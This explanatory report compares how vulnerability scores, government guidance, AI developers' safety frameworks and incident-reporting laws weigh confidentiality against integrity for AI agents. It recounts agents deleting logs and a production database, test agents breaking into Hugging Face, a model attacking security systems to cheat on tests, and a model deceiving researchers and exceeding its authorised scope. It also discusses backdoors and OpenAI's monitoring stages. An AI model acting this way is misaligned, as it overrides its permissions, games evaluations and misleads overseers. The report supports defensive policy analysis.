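The CVSS version 3.1 base score does not account for recoverability. A flaw that lets an attacker delete a database scores the same whether or not the owner has a backup. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) lists recovery and safety among several supplemental metrics, but FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specifies that in version 4.0 supplemental metrics "do not modify the final score". The recovery metric also concerns how a system restores its services after an attack, so it is a poor fit for leaked data, which can be impossible to take back even when every service is running normally.

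Version 4.0 does weight the properties unequally in one respect. An owner who adjusts the score can mark a loss of integrity or availability in a connected system as a danger to human safety, which counts for more than an ordinary high impact, but there is no such option for confidentiality. As in SP 800-82, integrity and availability get more weight because of the risk of physical injury. A leak can also endanger people, for example by revealing where someone is hiding from a violent partner, but the option doesn't cover that.

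Accidents are a bigger gap in CVSS for agents. CVSS scores software flaws, and an agent that misreads a request and deletes the wrong files with valid permissions may not have exploited one. Most of the cases of real harm that Wang, Alam and colleagues collected had no attacker. Some may have exposed a flaw that someone could fix and score, but many would never receive a CVSS score. An organisation that uses these scores to rank its security work could therefore overlook the kind of integrity failure that public reports most often attribute to agents.

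NIST has begun to treat such accidents as security incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May 2026 meeting of more than 400 participants. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the announcement uses where NIST's earlier publications use "AI".) The report covers harm from malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks, and NIST plans to update its incident response guidelines. Better guidelines would help owners contain an accident, but they wouldn't give it a severity score.

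### A score for agents

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, is developing a scoring system for agents called AIVSS. Version 0.5, from 2025, uses this formula:

AIVSS = ((*B* + *G*) / 2) × *T*

*B* is the flaw's CVSS base score. *G* is the sum of ten ratings of the agent, each 0, 0.5 or 1, for features such as autonomy, tool use, memory and unpredictability. *T* is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw and slightly less if they aren't.

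If attackers are exploiting a flaw with a base score of 8, it scores 4.5 in a simple assistant with a *G* of 1, and 8.5 in an agent with many tools, a long memory and a *G* of 9. The formula thus reflects the idea that the same flaw becomes more serious when a model can act.

The score doesn't favour integrity, though, because confidentiality and integrity enter only through *B*, and the ten ratings raise the score of a leak as much as that of a false payment. None of the ten measures whether anyone could reverse the damage. Oddly, averaging also lowers scores at the top of the scale. A flaw with a base score of 10 drops to 9 in an agent with a *G* of 8, even though that agent is more powerful than most.

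### The Five Eyes guidance of May 2026

In May 2026, security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint advice on agents. These countries form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* sorts the risks into five categories, and none of them is confidentiality, integrity or availability. Each category comes with an invented example:

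| Risk category | The agencies' example | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker takes over a minor tool and uses a procurement agent's rights to change contracts and approve payments | Integrity |
| Design and configuration | An attacker takes over a scheduling add-on, reaches customers' account data and manipulates billing | Confidentiality and integrity |
| Behaviour | An insider asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent deletes them | Integrity |
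| Structure | Agents that trust each other overload the system, spread false information and expose sensitive data | All three |
| Accountability | A group of agents approves a wrong payment or alters a record, and nobody can tell which agent caused the error | Integrity |

All five examples include an integrity failure, and only two include a leak. That may reflect what the agencies think is new about agents, but it doesn't show that they rank integrity above confidentiality. Two of the examples also show how integrity failures can be hard to detect or investigate. The procurement agent's logs look legitimate because the attacker acts under the agent's name, and the update agent destroys the evidence an investigator would need. The agencies therefore recommend keeping agents from writing to logs and having a person review any request to delete them.

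The agencies advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, then choose safeguards to match. They don't provide a scale or a formula for combining the three. For the accounts agent that received the false invoice, changing a backed-up spreadsheet would rank near the bottom. Paying a new supplier would rank much higher, because the money may be hard to recover. Sending contracts outside the firm would rank at least as high, because the disclosure couldn't be reversed. The classification therefore ranks the two integrity failures differently and can place a leak above both.

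Their advice on human approval is similarly mixed. They want a person to check actions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as resetting a system, deleting critical records or sending data out of a network. Requiring approval for the last of these mainly protects confidentiality. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that could decide this might exempt its own mistakes from review.

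Until standards and testing methods mature, the agencies want organisations to plan for agents to behave unexpectedly, "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". The lower task scores in some of Kang and colleagues' tests of POLAR give some idea of how much performance may be lost as a result.

Despite this emphasis on reversibility, the agencies are at least as strict about confidentiality as about integrity. They advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, "especially to sensitive data or critical systems", and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An organisation that followed this closely wouldn't let the accounts agent read its confidential contracts. Limiting access in advance protects data that, unlike a changed file, can't be restored once it leaks. Many companies already use agents for work that this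 advice would rule out.

The agencies also suggest having a second agent check new tasks and having agents check each other's outputs. This may catch random mistakes, but hostile text could fool both agents if they run on the same model. For high-stakes actions, the agencies want a person's approval as well as agreement among agents.

### What the US government asked, and what it heard

NIST's January 2026 request for advice on agents also gave some weight to reversibility. One of the nine questions NIST picked out for respondents with little time was how far developers have got in practice with "undoes, rollbacks, or negations" of an agent's unwanted actions.

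NIST asked no matching question about limiting the harm after a leak. That could suggest a lower priority for confidentiality, but it could also reflect how little anyone can do by then. In another priority question, NIST asks about technical controls and gives managing sensitive data as an example, so confidentiality appears in the request mainly as something to protect in advance. The nine did not include a question about how agents deal with people who aren't using them, such as the gym customer who lost a place on a waiting list.

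*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) is NIST's overview of the replies. Respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that security concerns are holding back the adoption of agents. They also agreed that the basic principles of computer security still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards. None of these points of agreement gives one of the three properties priority over the others.

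The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that the most common position, held by Amazon and Microsoft among others, was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks instead of building a separate one for agents. One of those frameworks is SP 800-53, the catalogue of safeguards that agencies choose from after rating their systems under FIPS 199 and FIPS 200. If NIST takes this route, the practice of treating the three properties equally will probably carry over to agents, unless the additions for agents cover reversibility or the power to act in more detail.

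### Lists that sort attacks by goal or by method

Lists of attacks also influence priorities, since security teams use them to decide what to look for. NIST's standard classification, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks on generative AI mainly by the attacker's goal: disrupting availability, violating integrity, compromising privacy, or enabling misuse, which means getting around restrictions on what a model will produce.

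Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as making a system work against its intended objectives and produce what the attacker wants. They describe manipulating an agent's use of tools as an integrity violation, but they list indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy because attackers can use it to violate any of the three.

Their index for generative AI has three entries under availability, six under integrity and nine under privacy. The entries are kinds of attack, and several appear more than once, so the totals reflect how finely researchers have divided each field rather than how much harm the attacks do. Vassilev and colleagues don't recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application. They also leave out failures without an attacker, such as an agent accidentally deleting a database, which CVSS usually leaves out too.

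OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* sorts its material differently. Its ten entries are:

1. Hijacking of an agent's goals
2. Misuse of tools
3. Abuse of identity and privileges
4. Weaknesses in the supply chain
5. Unexpected execution of code
6. Poisoning of memory and context
7. Insecure communication between agents
8. Cascading failures
9. Exploitation of people's trust in agents
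10. Rogue agents

Most of these entries describe someone or something gaining improper influence over what an agent does, which is close to an integrity failure. None is specifically about disclosure, whereas OWASP's 2025 list for language models has one entry for disclosing sensitive information and another for leaking a system's hidden instructions.

The contrast partly reflects a shift from confidentiality to integrity as models become agents, but the list for agents mostly names the ways things go wrong, not the harm that follows. EchoLeak would belong under the first entry, even though the only possible harm was a leak. A company using this list to decide what to prevent would do well to start with control of the agent, but it would need another source to decide which of its data and powers are most valuable.

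The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), from a company that sells security products, argues that NIST's classification and OWASP's lists each cover only part of the field. The Five Eyes agencies similarly warn that existing lists centred on language models may miss attacks specific to agents. In the 2025 edition of NIST's classification, the separate discussion of agents takes up less than a page.

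NIST released a draft successor, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), on 9 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 18 December. According to NIST (2026), the new edition focuses on attacks on agents and has a separate index for them.

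## How AI developers' safety frameworks and laws weight the three properties

The companies that build the most capable models have to stop attackers from copying or altering those models. They also have to protect everything a model can reach when it works as an agent. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a policy describing the safeguards the company applies as its models become able to do serious harm.

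AI developers' safety frameworks have long been most specific about the theft of model weights. In 2026 OpenAI became just as specific about what its own models do. New laws in California and New York and a European code of practice cover theft, tampering and loss of control, but rank them differently.

### Rules against the theft of weights

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, ties safeguards to what a model could help people do. If a model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known kind of biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that its developer guard against opportunistic theft of the weights. If a model could replace the few experts able to design a new kind, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Anthropic makes these recommendations for the whole industry but says it can't commit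 to following them without regard to what its competitors do.

The term SL4 comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), in which Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND set out five security levels. Each level describes the thieves that a developer could probably stop:

1. Amateurs
2. Professional hackers who put limited effort into any one target
3. Organised cybercrime groups and insiders
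4. The most capable hacking organisations, such as leading intelligence agencies, in most of their ordinary operations
5. The same organisations when the theft is a top priority

Google DeepMind uses the same scale. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the company's April 2026 update, reports that the company now sets "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks. This is RAND's second level with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced groups other than governments.

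OpenAI lists security controls instead of naming a security level. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal duties in California and Europe, the company promises to encrypt unreleased weights and to use controls such as requiring several people to approve access to them. It also runs models in isolated environments that restrict outgoing connections by default.

Nevo and colleagues focus on weights because a thief who copies them can run the model without paying for the expensive computing, data and research that produced it. Another reason, given in ConductAtlas' policy summary *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, is that someone with the weights can remove most of the model's safeguards. Nobody can recall a stolen copy, so nearly all the protection has to come before the theft.

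Detailed rules against theft don't show that theft is the most likely route to disaster. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that its main security standard had to stop. It reasoned that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to get it through a universal jailbreak, which bypasses a model's safeguards on many different requests, than by stealing the model. For AI that automates AI research, Anthropic wrote that the dangers "generally do not depend on model weight theft". They come from AI systems sabotaging the company's work from inside, which is an integrity failure.

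### Rules against tampering

A list that Anthropic published in October 2024 gives a rough test of whether theft gets more attention than tampering. It describes 17 security controls that Anthropic planned for ASL-3, the set of safeguards it now applies to its most powerful models. Four of the 17 mention model weights:

- research tools that work without direct access to the weights
- strict approval before anyone gets access
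- monitoring of that access
- fake weights that serve as bait for intruders

None of the 17 mentions tampering with weights or training data. At least four protect the integrity of software, for example by letting only approved programs run on employees' computers and by having the security team review changes to infrastructure.

The count understates the protection against tampering because some controls work against both theft and tampering. Requiring several people to approve access to the weights, for example, hinders a saboteur as well as a thief. But a saboteur who can insert false examples into the training data can change how the model behaves without access to the weights.

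OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has more specific rules about changes. Several people must review and approve any change to critical infrastructure, and OpenAI must keep records and have procedures for rolling changes back. The company also vets suppliers and software libraries. These rules cover systems and code, and the list of security controls doesn't single out training data.

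Anthropic's newer plans cover both tampering and theft. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated on 19 October 2026, defines the goal of its security work as preventing "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of its models. By January 2027, Anthropic aims to keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for signs of trouble, including suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. For the most capable models, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* also recommends controls that would apply to everyone in a company, including the chief executive, partly because insiders might modify a model without permission.

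The main argument for giving tampering this much attention is that a hidden change acts wherever the model is deployed. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model carries out 100 million tasks a day and a backdoor's trigger appears in one task in a million. The model then takes 100 harmful actions a day. A saboteur can use the developer's computers and the permissions customers have already given their agents, while a thief has to find computers to run the stolen model and then find victims.

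Tampering is easier for a developer to reverse than theft, because the developer can restore an earlier, clean version of the model. This works only if someone notices the change in time. If the altered model helped train its successor, the successor may need checking too. Anthropic similarly links irreversibility to detection when it writes that irreversible sabotage "would generally mean unnoticed" sabotage.

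Screening may not catch such a change. Anthropic's *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

Anthropic used to check a sample of its training data against its Constitution, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The check found nothing that existing reviews hadn't already caught, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. A recent repeat also found nothing. That is reassuring about obvious problems, but data designed to pass review would give the same result.

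Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether a model's output comes from a particular set of weights. As part of this work, it began adding digital signatures to all the text its models send internally, and the signatures have exposed one rare and harmless error. The check could reveal that someone had swapped one model for another, but not that a model had learned a backdoor in training, because the approved weights would contain the backdoor.

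### Rules for the developers' own agents

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI committed more firmly to security controls than to limits on its models' actions. It said it "will require" security controls for any model with dangerous capabilities at the level it calls High. It listed safeguards against a misaligned model, such as human approval of actions and logs that nobody can edit, only as examples of what it might do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of the document, points out that High capability triggers security controls in all three main risk areas. Safeguards against misaligned models probably apply in only one of them, cybersecurity.

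In the summer of 2026, during a test of hacking skills, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI then began rewriting its framework.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the immediate response. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and isolated risky work from the internet more strictly. It also expanded its monitoring, which now works in stages:

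1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces.
2. If they find something worrying, more powerful automated systems examine the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes.
4. For the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

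OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The monitoring system could interrupt a long attack like the one on Hugging Face, but the agent at PocketOS deleted a database in nine seconds. Only isolation and limited permissions can protect against mistakes that fast.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) treated unauthorised actions by a model as a route to severe harm separate from misuse by criminals. OpenAI tested for such actions with very hard hacking exercises in which a model could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra never did. OpenAI's monitors can also automatically stop suspicious actions by released models like Astra.

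OpenAI meanwhile maintained its protection against theft. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company now encrypts checkpoints, the copies of a model that it saves during training. It also requires a new model to pass an alignment test before employees can use it.

Anthropic recommends that developers who rely heavily on AI systems make a strong argument that those systems won't commit sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a global catastrophe. The evidence might include code review, monitoring, and tests showing that a model can't carry out sabotage unnoticed or isn't inclined to try. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers misalignment as well as misuse, though ConductAtlas describes the company's automated monitoring of model reasoning as exploratory. *New Google Framework Dubs AI Agents as 'Potential Insider Threats'* (Rowe, 2026) reports that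 Google DeepMind added a separate plan in June 2026 that treats its own agents as possible insider threats.

| Developer | Theft of weights | Tampering | Unauthorised actions by its models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | RAND's fourth level, recommended for the most dangerous models | Covers modified weights alongside stolen ones | A strong argument against irreversible sabotage |
| OpenAI | Encryption, approval by several people, restricted connections | Approval and rollback for critical changes | Isolation, with alerts and pauses on a fixed timetable |
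| Google DeepMind | RAND's second level with additions | RAND's scale doesn't grade it | Monitoring, partly exploratory |

Theft is the only one of the three dangers with an outside scale for comparing developers, but the rules on theft are not always the most detailed. OpenAI's timetable for stopping a misbehaving model is as precise as anything it has published about protecting weights.

### Which incidents developers must report

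California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification as well as unauthorised transfer. It also requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage
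- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

The first item treats reading, changing and stealing the weights alike. Under that item, a theft that hasn't yet hurt anyone doesn't have to be reported, even though the thief can keep the model forever. The last item requires no injury, so on this point California is stricter about a model's conduct than about the theft of its weights.

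Anthropic's June proposal for new legislation (2026) would drop the condition about injury. Any unauthorised removal of the weights would count. Unauthorised changes to the weights would count only if they were also deliberate and malicious, which would exclude accidental corruption.

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The amended act uses much the same list of incidents as California. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was broader and would have covered the theft or escape of weights, and a model acting without a user's request, whenever either was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm.

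Neither state sets one deadline for theft and another for tampering. California's shorter deadline depends on danger to life, whatever caused it.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does set different deadlines. The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs it must send a first report within these times after learning that its model was involved:

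| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights or a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The Code's deadlines make more sense as a measure of urgency than of severity, because a stolen model has a shorter deadline than a death, and the drafters presumably did not consider the theft more serious. A failing power grid can endanger more people every hour, and officials who hear about a theft quickly may still be able to trace the thief or warn likely targets. On that reading, the Code sets shorter deadlines for certain physical effects than for theft because they need the fastest response, and the order of the deadlines is weak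 evidence of which of the three properties matters most.

The Code's security rules are more clearly about confidentiality. They aim to limit the risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft, and they exempt a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. The exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain little from a model worse than a free one, but less sense for tampering, because a backdoor in a weaker model could still harm everyone who uses it.

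These laws wouldn't cover most of the damage in the case reports. The PocketOS deletion and the false police tip caused far less than $1 billion of damage and injured no one. The October 2026 theft from Binance cost about $6.3 billion, but people directed it, so it probably wouldn't count as a catastrophic incident caused by a model acting alone.

European data protection law covers much smaller incidents. The General Data Protection Regulation defines a personal data breach as a security breach that leads to personal data being destroyed, lost, altered, or disclosed or accessed without authorisation. An organisation must tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high.

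The 72-hour deadline is the same for altered data as for leaked data. In the earlier invented examples, a European clinic would have to report the 2,250 wrong dosages as well as the 10,000 leaked medical records. The duty to report depends on the danger to patients, not on which property failed. But the 72 hours start only when the clinic becomes aware of the breach, so undetected corruption could go unreported for months without the clinic missing the deadline.

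### Release decisions and rules of conduct

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in tests of staying within the scope of what it was authorised to do and in tests of reporting the actions it had taken (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

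Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. That makes the failures more serious, because a user who leaves an agent alone depends on it to stay within its task and report honestly afterwards.

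The decision shows that an integrity failure in a model's actions can now stop a release, but not that OpenAI ranks such failures above theft of the weights. Tests of a model's behaviour would rarely reveal a risk of theft, which depends mostly on the company's own security. Keeping a model within its authorised scope also protects confidentiality, since an agent that opens an app without permission may read private data there.

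Microsoft has proposed a code of conduct for its own models that ranks priorities more explicitly. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that the draft places human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down and fail a task rather than work around the rules. At the time of the report, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but it planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

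Under such a rule, the agent at PocketOS should have stopped when its login credentials didn't work, instead of searching for another key. But that agent also had written rules and broke them. The draft's order also suits office agents better than industrial control systems, which can be dangerous to stop.
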